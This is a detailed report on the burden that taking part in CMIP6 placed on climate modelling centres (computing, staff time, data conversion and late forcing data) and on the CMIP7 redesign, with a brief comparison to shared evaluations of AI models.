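# The burden of taking part in CMIP6, the redesign of CMIP7, and lessons for shared evaluation of AI models

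## How climate model comparison works and how CMIP6 grew

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research institutions from different countries run the same experiments on their own climate models and publish the results in a common format. CMIP began in 1995 and is part of the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates climate research across countries. The models are "coupled" because they link the atmosphere, a circulating ocean, land and sea ice, so that a change in one can affect the others.

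A climate model is a large computer program that simulates parts of the Earth and the exchanges between them. Many important processes happen on scales too small for the program to calculate, so each modelling team simplifies them in its own way. Two credible models given the same greenhouse gases can therefore simulate different amounts of warming. According to CMIP, comparing models helps researchers find out which results hold across models and which do not. Researchers know to be careful where models disagree, but agreement does not prove a result correct, because models can share a mistake.

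CMIP runs in phases, each with its own list of experiments. About 50 institutions took part in the sixth phase, CMIP6, and CMIP7 is now under way.

### One centre's way through a phase

A modelling centre is an institution that develops a climate model, runs the CMIP experiments on it and publishes the output. It starts by collecting forcing datasets, the common inputs that all models use in an experiment, such as past greenhouse gas concentrations, volcanic aerosols, the sun's output, land use or ozone. If centres choose their own inputs, nobody can tell whether two models differ because of their physics or their inputs. This happened in CMIP5. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (Durack, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), a history of the project by many of the people who built it, gives the example of two American centres, at NOAA and NASA, that simulated the same past with different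 records of solar variation, volcanic aerosols and land use. For CMIP6 the organisers gathered the main historical inputs, covering 1850 to 2014, in one place.

Inputs for future scenarios take longer to prepare because several teams have to work in sequence. *Bringing it all together* (Jones, Adloff and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. One community of modellers writes scenarios of population, economy and energy use, and turns them into emissions and land-use data. Other researchers join these data to the historical record and use simpler models to convert emissions into concentrations in the air. A modelling centre can run the scenario only after these steps are finished.

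Next the centre brings its model to a steady state, a step called spin-up. It sets the model to the conditions of 1850 and runs it until at least the surface climate settles. Spin-up can take several hundred simulated years (years of model time). The deep ocean would need hundreds or even thousands of simulated years to settle too, which is longer than most centres can run the model, so they stop earlier and later subtract the remaining drift. The official experiments begin only after spin-up.

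Every model must then run a small set of experiments called the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima), plus a simulation of the recent past. Eyring, Bony and colleagues (2016), in *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design*, set these minimum lengths:

- A control run under constant 1850 conditions, for 500 years. It gives the baseline for other experiments and reveals how much the model's climate varies on its own.
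- A run in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples, for 150 years. Researchers use it to estimate how far the model would warm in the long run.
- A run in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, for 150 years. It gives the pace of warming while the gas is still building up.
- An atmosphere-only run with observed sea temperatures and sea ice, for the 36 years from 1979 to 2014. Errors that remain here come from the atmosphere or the land.
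- The historical run, for the 165 years from 1850 to 2014, which researchers can set against real measurements. It sits outside the DECK proper because its forcing datasets change from phase to phase.

These add up to 1,001 simulated years for each version of a model. A centre that changes the resolution or the chemistry has a new version, and should run the core again if it wants to use that version in further CMIP6 experiments. The core was meant to add little to centres' computing, because Eyring and colleagues chose runs that centres mostly perform anyway while developing a model. Beyond the core, centres choose among the optional experiments.

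The model's raw output is of little use to outsiders, so the centre has to convert it. The centre consults the data request, which lists the output variables that CMIP asks centres to save and publish for each experiment (monthly surface temperature or daily rainfall, for instance). It rewrites each variable into its own file, in a standard format with agreed names and units, so that anyone's analysis code can read any model's output. Durack and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter format introduced in CMIP3 burdened centres that had to rewrite their data in an unfamiliar way.

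The centre also documents its model on a common template, but this has worked badly. In CMIP5 the documentation tool arrived late and was so complex that the tool's maintainers entered much of the information themselves after the phase ended. The replacement for CMIP6 was also late.

Finally, the centre publishes its files through the Earth System Grid Federation, a network of data centres from which anyone can download them. Centres also deal with problems found after publication. Users and centres have logged more than 460 problems in CMIP6 data, and centres have resolved over half of them by adding information or producing the dataset again. In CMIP3, one centre's entire contribution had to be withdrawn after users' reports exposed a serious bug in its model.

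### From one experiment to 322

In CMIP1's only experiment, centres ran their models under a fixed present-day climate and sent in 23 variables, mostly seasonal averages. The table shows the growth since then. The model counts for the first three phases come from CMIP, the count of 132 registered models for CMIP6 comes from CMIP's home page, and the remaining figures come from Durack and colleagues.

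| Phase | Planning began | Models | Experiments | Variables requested | Archive size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 18 | 1 | 23 | about 1 GB |
| CMIP2 (with its extension, CMIP2+) | 1997 | 18 | 2 | 28 | about 500 GB |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 25 | 12 | 143 | 39 TB |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | from 26 centres | 37 | 986 | 1.5 PB |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 132 registered, from 49 centres | 322 | 2,062 | more than 16 PB |

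A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes. The archive sizes exclude duplicates; with the copies held at several data centres, CMIP6 totals 27.5 PB. There was no formal CMIP4. Insiders used that name for a small set of extra experiments that a few centres ran after CMIP3. The organisers then skipped to CMIP5 so that the phase number would match that of the climate assessment it informed.

CMIP3 was the first phase in which modelling centres simulated the twentieth century, so their output could be compared directly with observations. They also ran projections of the twenty-first century. The organisers opened the archive to everyone, which extended the project's audience to people studying floods, crops or regional adaptation, many of whom had requests of their own. CMIP5 then added experiments on the carbon cycle, ancient climates, clouds and ten-year forecasts. Several of these came from groups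 that had previously run their comparisons separately.

CMIP grew mainly because the organisers asked more of each participant, and only a little because more models took part in each phase. From CMIP3 to CMIP6, the number of models rose about fivefold, while the number of experiments rose 27-fold and the number of variables 14-fold.

### The structure of CMIP6

In a two-year consultation after CMIP5, centres told the CMIP Panel, the small committee of scientists that oversees the project, that the project's scope was already taxing their resources. Some said its schedule had begun to distort the way they developed their models. The Panel, whose members wrote the overview by Eyring and colleagues, responded by splitting CMIP6 in two. Centres had to complete the DECK and the historical run to take part, and all other experiments went to the MIPs.

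A MIP, or model intercomparison project, is a group of researchers with one scientific question who ask centres to run a set of experiments. One MIP studies how clouds amplify or dampen warming, another studies the melting of the ice sheets, and another studies scenarios of future emissions. The Panel received close to 30 proposals and endorsed 21, based on ten criteria. One criterion was that about eight centres had to commit to all of a MIP's top-priority (Tier 1) experiments. For every endorsed MIP, at least ten centres said they intended to take part.

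The resulting menu held about 190 experiments and 40,000 simulated years, forty times as many years as the required core. Around half of the years were in Tier 1.

Durack and colleagues give later counts of 22 MIPs and 322 experiments. They leave out four of the original 21 MIPs, which requested extra output but no experiments of their own. They then add five entries to the remaining 17: the DECK, two MIPs that joined in 2018 (on carbon dioxide removal and polar warming), and two smaller, later projects on what happens after emissions reach zero and on the effect of the COVID-19 lockdowns. The number of experiments rose from 190 to 322 by March 2020 because MIPs kept registering new ones after the overview paper was published.

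### How the requests piled up

CMIP6 had 322 experiments, a total that nobody had chosen. The Panel judged proposals on scientific merit, overlap with other proposals and support among centres, and it acted to reduce duplication. But none of its ten criteria limited the total. A MIP with a good question and eight willing centres could pass, however many experiments other MIPs had already requested. The Panel oversaw only the Tier 1 experiments, and MIPs could propose more in Tiers 2 and 3.

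The output list grew in the same way. For CMIP5, the organisers had requested variables a whole table at a time. For CMIP6, according to CMIP's *WGCM Infrastructure Panel*, centres had to save a set of variables chosen specifically for each of more than 300 experiments. The leaders of each MIP requested what their own analysis needed, and a British data centre merged the requests into a database. An advisory board for people who study climate impacts asked for about 477 variables. MIPs could also request output from the DECK and the historical run, so even a centre that ran only these core simulations received requests from MIPs whose experiments it had declined. Durack and colleagues concede that the merged request was too complex for any one person at a centre or among the organisers to review carefully.

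Everything beyond the core was formally voluntary. Centres had felt obliged to run every experiment in CMIP5, and the organisers wanted to relieve that pressure by letting each centre choose none, some or all of the MIPs. But the centres received one merged list, and Eyring and colleagues encouraged them to go beyond Tier 1 and run the full suite. A centre's staff could easily mistake such a list for a set of requirements.

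Centres also had to meet a deadline. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, does not run CMIP, but its reports draw heavily on papers that use CMIP output. Centres therefore had to finish early enough for other scientists to analyse the data and publish. In the World Meteorological Organization's *Contributions to Climate Science of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, members of the CMIP Panel expected most of the MIP experiments to take place in 2017 and 2018, with research following from 2018 to 2020. But centres published only 0.1 PB in 2018, followed by 3.3 PB in 2019 and 3.1 PB in 2020, so most of the early output arrived in the years planned for analysis. Annalisa Cherchi, commenting in the open review of *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, recalled that the IPCC's assessment of projections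 was delayed because too few papers on CMIP6 output were ready.

Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) write in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* that the investment falls mostly on the modelling community, while credit in the scientific literature goes to those who analyse the output. In CMIP's forerunner of 1989, by contrast, the American programme that organised the comparison also gave 12 centres the computer time to take part. That project compared only atmosphere models. Storage was scarce, and organisers, modellers and analysts negotiated at length over a list of 32 variables. By CMIP6, a MIP could add an experiment without having to find the computer time to run it.

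The people who requested experiments overlapped with the people who had to do the work. Centres helped to design CMIP6, and their scientists sat on the Panel and led MIPs. But a scientist who argues for an experiment is often not the colleague who has to convert its output, and a centre that agrees to support MIPs one at a time may not add up the total work it has promised.

Scientists still disagree about whether the growth was worth it. Bjorn Stevens, who was on the Panel that designed CMIP6, wrote in the same open review that most of what there was to learn from CMIP had been learned by CMIP3, and asked what science the later effort had produced. Download records give him some support, since about 16 of the 322 experiments account for roughly 90% of recorded CMIP6 downloads. But a specialised experiment can settle an important question even if few people use its data. An anonymous referee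 pointed out that the papers describing the individual MIPs have generally drawn more than 100 citations each, which suggests that most of the MIPs found an audience. Neither figure shows whether fewer experiments could have produced the same knowledge.

### The same problem in AI evaluation

People who design shared tests for AI models have reason to study this history. An evaluation is a defined test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, with a rule for scoring it. A shared protocol is an agreed set of evaluations that several developers run, or allow others to run, in the same way. Government institutes, academics and outside auditors would each bring tests for the risk they study. Each test could look modest on its own, but frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them, would bear the combined burden. This participation burden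 would include computing, storage, staff time, calendar time and disclosure, and much of it would fall in the weeks before a launch, when developers have the least time to spare. Disclosure is probably harder for them than for climate centres, which routinely publish their output, because what a developer discloses may help a competitor.

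## Measuring what CMIP6 cost modelling centres and what they objected to

An organiser can find out how much a shared protocol burdens its participants by measuring their work or by asking them. The CMIP community did both for CMIP6 and got different answers. The measurements covered computing, which grows with the number and size of the experiments, but respondents to CMIP's survey complained far more about late inputs than about size.

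### Metering the runs

Climate modellers have a common set of 12 performance measurements called CPMIP (the Computational Performance Model Intercomparison Project). In *The computational and energy cost of simulation and storage for climate science*, Acosta, Palomas and colleagues (2024) collected these measurements from 14 institutions, most of them European, which ran 33 model configurations for CMIP6. Six of the measurements are directly relevant to the burden of taking part. The examples below come from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's runs of EC-Earth3, a model that several European institutes share.

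- **Simulated years per day** is the amount of model time that the computer completes in 24 hours of running. EC-Earth3 completed 15.2 years a day, so a 500-year control run needs 33 days of running.
- **Actual simulated years per day** also counts the time when the model is not running, for example while it waits in the queue for a shared supercomputer. EC-Earth3's speed dropped to 9.87, which stretches the control run to 51 days.
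- **Core-hours per simulated year** measures the computing. One core-hour is one processor core working for one hour. EC-Earth3 ran on 768 cores, so a simulated year took 768 × 24 ÷ 15.2 = 1,213 core-hours.
- **Coupling cost** is the share of core-hours that goes on linking the atmosphere, ocean and other components. It includes translating data from one component's grid to another's, and the time when processors sit idle because one component has finished before the rest. For EC-Earth3 it was 8%.
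- **Data output cost** compares the core-hours of a run that saves its results with those of a run that does not. EC-Earth3's ratio was 1.12, so saving the output made the run 12% more expensive.
- **Energy per simulated year** was 44.1 million joules for EC-Earth3, or about 12 kilowatt-hours.

A simulated year took 379 core-hours in a low-resolution model at Germany's Max Planck Institute for Meteorology and 588,931 in the most detailed British model, over 1,500 times as many. With delays included, the British model completed about a third of a simulated year per day, so a 500-year control run on it would take about four years. More detailed models need more computing because a finer grid has more points and forces the model to advance in shorter time steps (CMIP, 2026). CMIP counts the size of its experiments in simulated years, but the computing a centre needs for them also depends on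 how many core-hours its model uses per simulated year.

Coupling took between 5% and 15% of the core-hours in most of the 16 configurations for which centres reported it, and more than 20% in four. This share tended to rise when centres spread a model over more processors. Coupling uses core-hours whenever a centre runs a coupled model for any purpose, so CMIP did not create this overhead, but each extra experiment adds to it.

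Two British institutions ran the same model, HadGEM3-GC3.1-LL, but saving output added 3% to the computing at the Met Office and 41% at the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC). Acosta and colleagues could not tell from the metrics whether the difference came from the computers or from the way each institution had set up the output.

Acosta and colleagues report that delays caused overheads of up to 78%, measured as lost speed. The Norwegian model NorESM2-LM ran at 13.84 simulated years a day, but at only 3.03 once delays were counted, so its runs took more than four times as long as the computing alone. The paper's abstract attributes the 78% to queueing, but centres that counted only queueing reported overheads below 20%. Those that reported much higher figures had also counted system interruptions or workflow management. Acosta and colleagues conclude that queueing alone adds around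 10–20%.

How long a centre takes to run its simulations also depends on its access to a computer. Delays reduced the speed of HadGEM3-GC3.1-LL by 11% at the Met Office and by 75% at NERC. EC-Earth3 lost about a third of its speed in Barcelona and none at the Dutch meteorological institute, which had immediate access to its machine. Organisers cannot predict these differences from the protocol and the model alone.

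Running the 1,001 simulated years of CMIP6's required core once accounted for little of the computing. The EC-Earth institutes reported 28,105 useful years, meaning simulated years whose data had scientific value. The French centre IPSL reported 75,000, nearly twice the 40,000 years in the full set of CMIP6 experiments. The work can exceed that total because centres repeat an experiment many times from slightly different starting points, to separate the effect of greenhouse gases from chance variations in the weather. Some also run several versions of a model. CMIP did not ask for all the useful years, since they include runs that centres kept for their own analysis.

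### From computing to energy and emissions

Acosta and colleagues estimated emissions with two formulas:

energy = useful simulated years × energy per simulated year

emissions = energy × carbon factor × data-centre overhead

The carbon factor is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, and it depends on the supplier or the country. The data-centre overhead accounts for the electricity used by cooling and other services. An overhead of 1.35 means the data centre uses 35% more electricity than its computers alone.

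For EC-Earth, the calculation runs as follows:

1. 28,105 years × 44.1 million joules = 1.24 trillion joules, or 344 megawatt-hours.
2. 344 megawatt-hours × 357 kg of CO2 equivalent per megawatt-hour = 123 tonnes.
3. 123 tonnes × 1.35 = 166 tonnes.

Acosta and colleagues print 165 tonnes; the difference is rounding.

The total of 1,692 tonnes covers only eight of the 49 institutions registered for CMIP6. Fourteen supplied performance data, but *Energy and CO2 Footprint of Climate Model Intercomparison Projects* (2026) confirms that only these eight had complete data. The total can't be scaled up to all of CMIP6 because one large centre, the Met Office, accounts for 868 tonnes, just over half.

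Some of the entries are doubtful. The Italian centre CMCC reported 329 tonnes for fewer than 1,000 simulated years, which Acosta and colleagues suspect is an overestimate. Their tables support this suspicion, because CMCC's model used 1.7 times as many core-hours per simulated year as EC-Earth3 but supposedly 38 times as much energy. They also thought the Met Office's energy use was high for the number of years it simulated, and attributed this to storing 10.4 PB of data. But the Met Office's models used at least 11 times as much energy per simulated year as EC-Earth3, which is enough to explain the total without storage.

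Emissions are a poor measure of burden because they depend heavily on the electricity supply. NERC used more energy than the EC-Earth institutes but reported zero emissions because it bought electricity on a green tariff. The French group CNRM-CERFACS used five times as much energy as the EC-Earth institutes but emitted less, 97 tonnes against 165.

The formula also counts only useful years, so it excludes spin-up and any runs that centres discarded. Five institutions reported core-hours for both useful runs and all runs. Of the 817 million core-hours they used in total, 374 million went into useful runs. The estimate therefore omits more than half of their computing, even though a centre cannot take part in CMIP without a spin-up and needs more computing time to repeat runs after mistakes.

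Even twice that figure would be small. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) compares the 1,692 tonnes with the 180 million tonnes that the world's data centres emit each year, about 100,000 times as much. Acosta and colleagues compare it with the emissions of their own research group in Barcelona, where about 80 people are responsible for almost 800 tonnes a year, including commuting, travel and computing. By that standard 1,692 tonnes is considerable, but it does not explain why centres complained.

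### Staff time and the price of computing

Five institutions also reported the staff time they spent running the simulations. Acosta and colleagues print these figures without analysing them. The table lists them beside a rough price for the computing, based on €0.02 per core-hour, which CMIP takes as representative for a supercomputer in 2026. Older machines may have cost more per core-hour.

| Institution | Useful simulated years | Core-hours, all runs | Person-months | Computing at €0.02 per core-hour |
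|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNRM-CERFACS | 47,000 | 365 million | 450 | €7.3 million |
| IPSL | 75,000 | 320 million | 200 | €6.4 million |
| NorESM | 23,096 | 80 million | 150 | €1.6 million |
| EC-Earth | 28,105 | 46 million | 115 | €0.9 million |
| CMCC | 965 | 2 million (useful runs only) | 7 | €0.04 million |

If a month of staff time cost €8,000 including overheads, staff cost about as much as computing at the EC-Earth institutes, half as much at CNRM-CERFACS, and a quarter as much at IPSL. Each person-month produced between 100 and 375 useful simulated years, so more simulation took more staff time as well as more computing.

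These person-months probably understate the labour. Acosta and colleagues define them as the work of running the simulations, which may not include converting the output, documenting the model or dealing with errors that users report later. They also leave out the work that staff would otherwise have done, as do measurements of supercomputer use. An anonymous referee of Durack and colleagues' history of CMIP warned that a team with limited resources may have little time to improve its model between phases, and may avoid risky changes.

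Measuring these costs also takes staff time. Centres often left out the coupling cost, the data output cost and the memory measurements, which are harder to collect than speed. Some said they lacked the time because their priority during CMIP6 was the science. Others submitted values so far out of line with the rest that Acosta and colleagues had to ask them to check and recalculate. Acosta and colleagues recommend that centres agree on definitions before the runs begin, collect the data during the runs and automate as much of the collection as possible. They also recommend recording queueing and interruptions separately, which would have prevented the confusion over the 78%.

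### The $3 billion estimate

Bjorn Stevens, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, argued in *A Perspective on the Future of CMIP* (2024) that CMIP's usefulness for climate services had increased its "operational burden", the routine production work it requires of research institutions. The institute's summary of his commentary, *Coordinating climate modeling to stimulate climate science*, puts the scale of this activity at a far larger figure, an estimated $3 billion.

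The summary contains no calculation behind the $3 billion and does not specify whether the money covers one phase or thirty years, or whether it includes developing the models and buying the computers. A rough check shows how much these choices matter. Nine institutions reported about 1.1 billion core-hours for their useful runs, which would cost around €23 million at €0.02 per core-hour. Doubling that to allow for spin-up and discarded runs gives about €50 million. If all 49 institutions had spent as much as the average of these nine, which include some of the heaviest users, the bill would be around €270 million, roughly a tenth of Stevens's figure.

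So if $3 billion is right, most of it must have gone on things other than CMIP6 computing, such as salaries, model development, storage or earlier phases. Much of that spending would have happened without CMIP, because institutions also build climate models for other reasons. The estimate may fairly indicate the resources that CMIP draws on, but it does not measure what a centre would save by declining to take part.

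### Asking the community

The World Climate Research Programme surveyed the CMIP community in early 2022 and received 318 responses. Eleanor O'Rourke, director of CMIP's International Project Office, presented the results in *CMIP6 Community Survey Outcomes* (2022) to the working group that oversees CMIP. Nearly three quarters of respondents worked in Europe or North America, and 85% worked in high-income countries.

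Some respondents wrote that CMIP had become too large, but only 14% were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with its size. Respondents liked the general structure of a core plus optional MIPs, and 87% were satisfied with the choice of DECK experiments. O'Rourke noted that the high number of MIPs and experiments had burdened modelling centres, and that respondents had also suggested new MIPs.

The forcing datasets drew much more criticism. Forty-five percent of respondents were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with them, and the delay in supplying the data was the most common complaint in the survey. Delays to the datasets for future scenarios caused particular trouble because the deadline for the IPCC's report did not move, which left centres less time to use them. Respondents wanted a central, properly funded supply of forcing data, and one estimate was that a new set takes three years to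 prepare.

O'Rourke gave no percentages for the complaints about paperwork, but they were specific:

- The data request was too long and complex, was hard to interpret and went through too many versions. Some respondents thought that it gave too many variables a high priority, at a cost to the centres.
- Converting output to the common format placed a considerable burden on centres, and may have kept some institutions from taking part.
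- Centres found the model documentation burdensome and confusing. Many did not complete it, and few people used it.

Centres resented filling in the documentation, and left much of it incomplete because it was such a burden. Hardly anyone read the result, so it seems the clearest waste of effort, but O'Rourke also reported that climate services, among others, had trouble because so much was missing.

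### Why the 14% may understate the centres' burden

The survey combined responses from the centres, which bear the burden of each extra experiment, with responses from scientists who only analyse the output and have good reason to be satisfied with a large CMIP. In its call for responses, CMIP had said it was particularly keen to hear from users of the data.

The questionnaire, WCRP's *CMIP Community next steps survey*, asked respondents whether they belonged to a modelling centre, led a MIP, analysed output or had some other role, and they could tick more than one. The organisers could still have compared the groups, but O'Rourke's presentation pools the answers. The CMIP International Project Office's *CMIP6 Community Survey Results* (2023) describes the work as a first-stage analysis and says that some groups were underrepresented.

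Fourteen per cent of the 318 respondents is about 45 people, and 49 institutions took part in CMIP6. The dissatisfied respondents could in principle have included someone from almost every centre, or nobody from any. Without separate figures for the centres, the 14% is evidence about the CMIP community as a whole but very weak evidence about the centres themselves.

The question was also about people's satisfaction with CMIP's "size and scale", rather than the burden it placed on them. Someone could have spent two exhausting years on CMIP6 and still think it was worth its size, and some dissatisfied people may have wanted a larger project. The questionnaire did not ask how many hours a centre had spent or which tasks had taken longest.

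The low figure of 14% can also be read as evidence in favour of CMIP6's structure. A centre that found CMIP6 too large could decline some of the MIPs, but a centre that needed forcing data could only wait. The freedom to choose may have made the size tolerable. The survey cannot show which reading is right. Despite the low figure, O'Rourke's closing recommendations for CMIP7 included fewer experiments and a lighter burden on centres.

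### The same complaints after CMIP5

An earlier survey did separate the comments of modelling groups from those of users on several topics. In 2013 the CMIP Panel wrote to 101 representatives of modelling groups, MIPs and related organisations, and half of them replied. *Synthesis WCRP Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 5 (CMIP5) Survey* (Eyring and Stouffer, 2013) lists the two groups' comments side by side, but it doesn't count how many people made each comment. Most of the "users" were chairs of scientific groups rather than ordinary users who download the data.

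Modelling groups asked the organisers to consider cutting the number of simulations in both the mandatory core and the optional tiers. One suggestion was to split CMIP into several MIPs so that each group could join only the ones that interested it, and the Panel then did this for CMIP6.

Users who responded to the survey objected to the size for a different reason. They wrote that a long list of experiments overwhelms many modelling groups, so each group runs a different selection. This leaves gaps in the archive, and an analyst who needs two particular experiments from the same model often finds only one. The users wanted a small core of experiments that more groups would complete.

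Yet respondents also listed many experiments they felt were missing, including larger sets of historical runs and future volcanic eruptions. One modelling group saw an advantage in CMIP5's size because, although the project had tied up many resources, it had also given the institute access to more than it normally had. A demanding international commitment can help a centre argue for computer time, so a smaller protocol does not necessarily leave participants with more resources for other work.

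Much of the remaining criticism concerned timing. Forcing data arrived very late. The organisers were still changing the list of output variables and their units at a late stage, which caused problems for groups that had already converted and archived their data. They also changed some experiments after groups had begun running them. The experiment plan was readable enough for scientists, but it left out details that staff needed to set up the runs, which created hidden work at some centres. The documentation tool was late, and its forms did not fit the way some groups had built their models. One respondent proposed moving the schedule forward by two years, on the assumption that it would slip by one.

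The Panel acted on the complaints about size by cutting the required core of long-term experiments from 1,718 simulated years in CMIP5 to 1,001 in CMIP6. But the optional part grew: CMIP5's two optional tiers of long-term experiments totalled 3,765 years, while CMIP6 offered about 39,000 beyond the core.

The complaints about timing had less effect. In *CMIP5 Scientific Gaps and Recommendations for CMIP6*, Stouffer, Eyring and colleagues (2017) used the CMIP5 survey mainly to identify unanswered scientific questions, such as how strongly a given change in greenhouse gases or aerosols pushes each model's climate. When the organisers planned the CMIP6 survey, Lamarque, Arblaster and colleagues judged in *CMIP6 Survey* that many concerns from the CMIP5 survey were still valid, so there was little point in asking the same questions again.

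### Converting the data in Germany

DICAD was a German project that helped the country's centres run, convert and publish their CMIP6 simulations. Its *Lessons Learned* describes the daily work more closely and records what the project's members thought had gone wrong.

One member called converting model output to CMIP's format the bottleneck. CMIP changed its standard for variables so often that the conversion software and the quality checks no longer matched. The data request also kept changing, so centres that ran their models before it was final had to convert their output again and supply whatever was missing. Centres that waited still had to adapt their models' output, which could take a long time, before they could start the runs. Members wanted CMIP7 to freeze the request once the first model starts running.

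Staffing made this worse. Scientists who could read their own model's raw output had little incentive to convert it for other people, and they prioritised papers and conference talks. Centres therefore hired student assistants for short periods. The students missed the official workshops, needed separate training and had too little time to understand a project as complicated as CMIP6. Members also disagreed about whether modellers or data managers should do the conversion. One said the two groups were drifting apart and no longer understood each other's point of view.

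Computing power was easier to find. The German Climate Computing Centre gave priority to the high-resolution scenario runs of two models, and the teams finished them in about two months. Storage was tighter, partly because conversion was slow. The project had requested space for the experiments, but it also had to keep raw output on disk until conversion and then store the converted copies. Other projects lent it more than 500 terabytes at short notice.

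DICAD's members also noted that CMIP6 had produced less than 10 PB of data at the time, compared with an estimate of 20 PB. They attributed this to a shortage of staff, limited computing and storage, and data conversion that took more work than expected. If they were right, the burden also kept centres from publishing some data, and neither the CPMIP measurements nor the download records would show this. One member expected CMIP to have a lower priority at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in future.

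About ten people took part in the discussion, and many of them worked on data, so they would naturally dwell on data problems. But a much wider group made the same complaints about conversion and changing specifications in the 2013 and 2022 surveys.

### Which complaints were about size

All of this is informally called "CMIP fatigue", but O'Rourke, Eyring and Stouffer, and DICAD's members write instead of burden, pressure and missing resources. The phrase is misleading if it suggests that centres were simply tired of running so many experiments. The table sorts the main complaints by cause, with an assessment of whether a shorter list of experiments would have helped.

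| Complaint | Cause | Would fewer experiments have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Too many MIPs and experiments | Size | Yes |
| Too many high-priority variables | Size | Only with a shorter list of variables as well |
| Late forcing data | Lateness | Hardly, because the historical run in the core needs them too |
| Data request with too many versions | Changing specifications | Partly, because there would have been fewer requests to merge |
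| Conversion to the common format | Paperwork | Partly, because there would have been less output to convert |
| Burdensome documentation | Paperwork | Little, because a centre must describe its model however many experiments it runs |

The objection to CMIP6's size has the least support in the 2022 survey but the most in the measurements of computing use, where nearly all of the computing went to work beyond a single run of the core experiments. The objection to lateness has the best evidence, since it was the most common complaint in 2022 and had already come up in 2013. The evidence on changing specifications and paperwork consists of comments without numbers, but they are detailed, consistent and from people who did the work.

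The causes also compound one another. If CMIP changes the definition of a variable after the runs, a centre has to convert that variable again for every experiment in which it saved it, so the same late change creates far more work for a centre with 100 experiments than for one with ten. A shorter list of experiments would have reduced the work caused by each mistake in the specifications, but it would not have delivered the forcing data any sooner.

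## Choosing a required core and leaving the rest optional

For CMIP7, the organisers kept a required core, stopped endorsing whole MIPs and drew up a shorter list of priority experiments. Dunne and colleagues, who set out the design, present it partly as a response to complaints about CMIP6. To publish output under CMIP7, a centre must run the DECK. It can then choose any of the experiments in the Assessment Fast Track, which CMIP picked from the MIPs to serve the next climate assessments and the climate services that rely on the same output. The MIPs continue as "community MIPs" and set their own timetables.

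CMIP7's required core is slightly larger than CMIP6's, and its list of recommended experiments is much shorter. A centre's total work could still rise or fall, because nobody has limited what the community MIPs may ask for.

### The required core

Five of the DECK's eight experiments were already compulsory in CMIP6. The table gives the minimum length of a single run of each, in simulated years. The CMIP6 figures come from Eyring and colleagues.

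| Experiment | Purpose | CMIP6 | CMIP7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control run under constant 1850 conditions | Baseline for other runs; reveals drift and natural variability | 500 | 400 |
| Carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples | Long-term warming and the feedbacks behind it | 150 | 300 |
| Carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year | Pace of warming while the gas builds up | 150 | 150 |
| Historical run from 1850 | Comparison with observations; starting point for scenarios | 165 | 172 |
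| Atmosphere-only run with observed sea temperatures and ice | Errors that arise in the atmosphere or land | 36 | 43 |
| Fixed-sea run under 1850 conditions | Baseline for the two runs below | not required | 30 |
| Fixed-sea run with present-day human influences | How hard those influences push the model's climate | not required | 30 |
| Fixed-sea run with quadrupled carbon dioxide | How hard the extra gas pushes the model's climate | not required | 30 |
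| **Total** | | **1,001** | **1,155** |

The three fixed-sea runs, which CMIP6 only strongly encouraged, measure effective radiative forcing, which is how much a change such as extra carbon dioxide upsets the balance between the energy the planet absorbs and what it sends back to space, before the oceans have had time to warm. A centre holds sea temperatures and sea ice at the model's own 1850 values, runs the atmosphere with and without the change, and compares the energy balance of the two runs. Without this measurement, a researcher who sees one model warm more than another can't tell whether it responded more strongly to the same forcing or had a larger forcing. Scientists had already listed the lack of this measurement as a gap after CMIP5. The runs don't simulate the ocean, so they need less computing than coupled runs of the same length.

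The required core totals 1,155 simulated years, 15% more than in CMIP6, but 150 of those years may not be required. Dunne and colleagues list 300 years for the CO2-quadrupling run in their table, but in the text they only recommend going beyond 150. A centre that stopped at 150 would run 1,005 years in total, almost the same as the CMIP6 minimum. Coupled runs, which take most of the computing, rise from 965 years in CMIP6 to 1,022 if those 150 years are included, and fall to 872 if they are not.

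The extension to 300 years came from the paper's open review. The draft had listed 150 years, with 300 in brackets. Mark Zelinka and five other members of the steering committee of the cloud feedback MIP asked for a minimum of 300, with 1,000 in brackets. They cited a study of ten models in which researchers needed 400 years to estimate long-term warming to within 5%, and argued that continuing an existing run is usually easier than starting a new one. Dunne and colleagues accepted the change. The scientific case is good, but one MIP's comment had doubled the listed length of an experiment in the required core, and CMIP6's requests grew in much the same way.

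The review also removed some work. In CMIP7 a centre can run the DECK with prescribed concentrations of carbon dioxide in the air, as most models have done, or with prescribed emissions, from which the model calculates how much stays in the air. The draft required centres that used only emissions to do an additional control run with prescribed concentrations. Chris Jones, one of the referees, asked why they needed it if their first control run was stable, and the authors then encouraged the additional run instead of requiring it.

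A centre that uses both methods must do a second control run and a second historical run, which adds 572 simulated years at the listed minimum lengths. In the CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (2024), 18 of the 28 centres that responded planned to use both. For many centres, this choice will therefore add more to the core than all the changes in the table combined.

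The DECK also requires the same minimum run lengths for slow models as for fast ones. Even the shorter control run would take more than three years at the speed the most detailed British model ran in CMIP6.

### The end of MIP endorsement

Endorsement in CMIP6 tied all the MIPs to one timetable. According to Dunne and colleagues, the merged request looked like a single block, and centres put more pressure on themselves because they were eager to finish everything in time for the IPCC.

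In CMIP7 the organisers endorse selected experiments rather than whole MIPs. A community MIP can still use CMIP's forcing datasets, file standards and archive. It can also adopt only some of the standards, or work entirely on its own.

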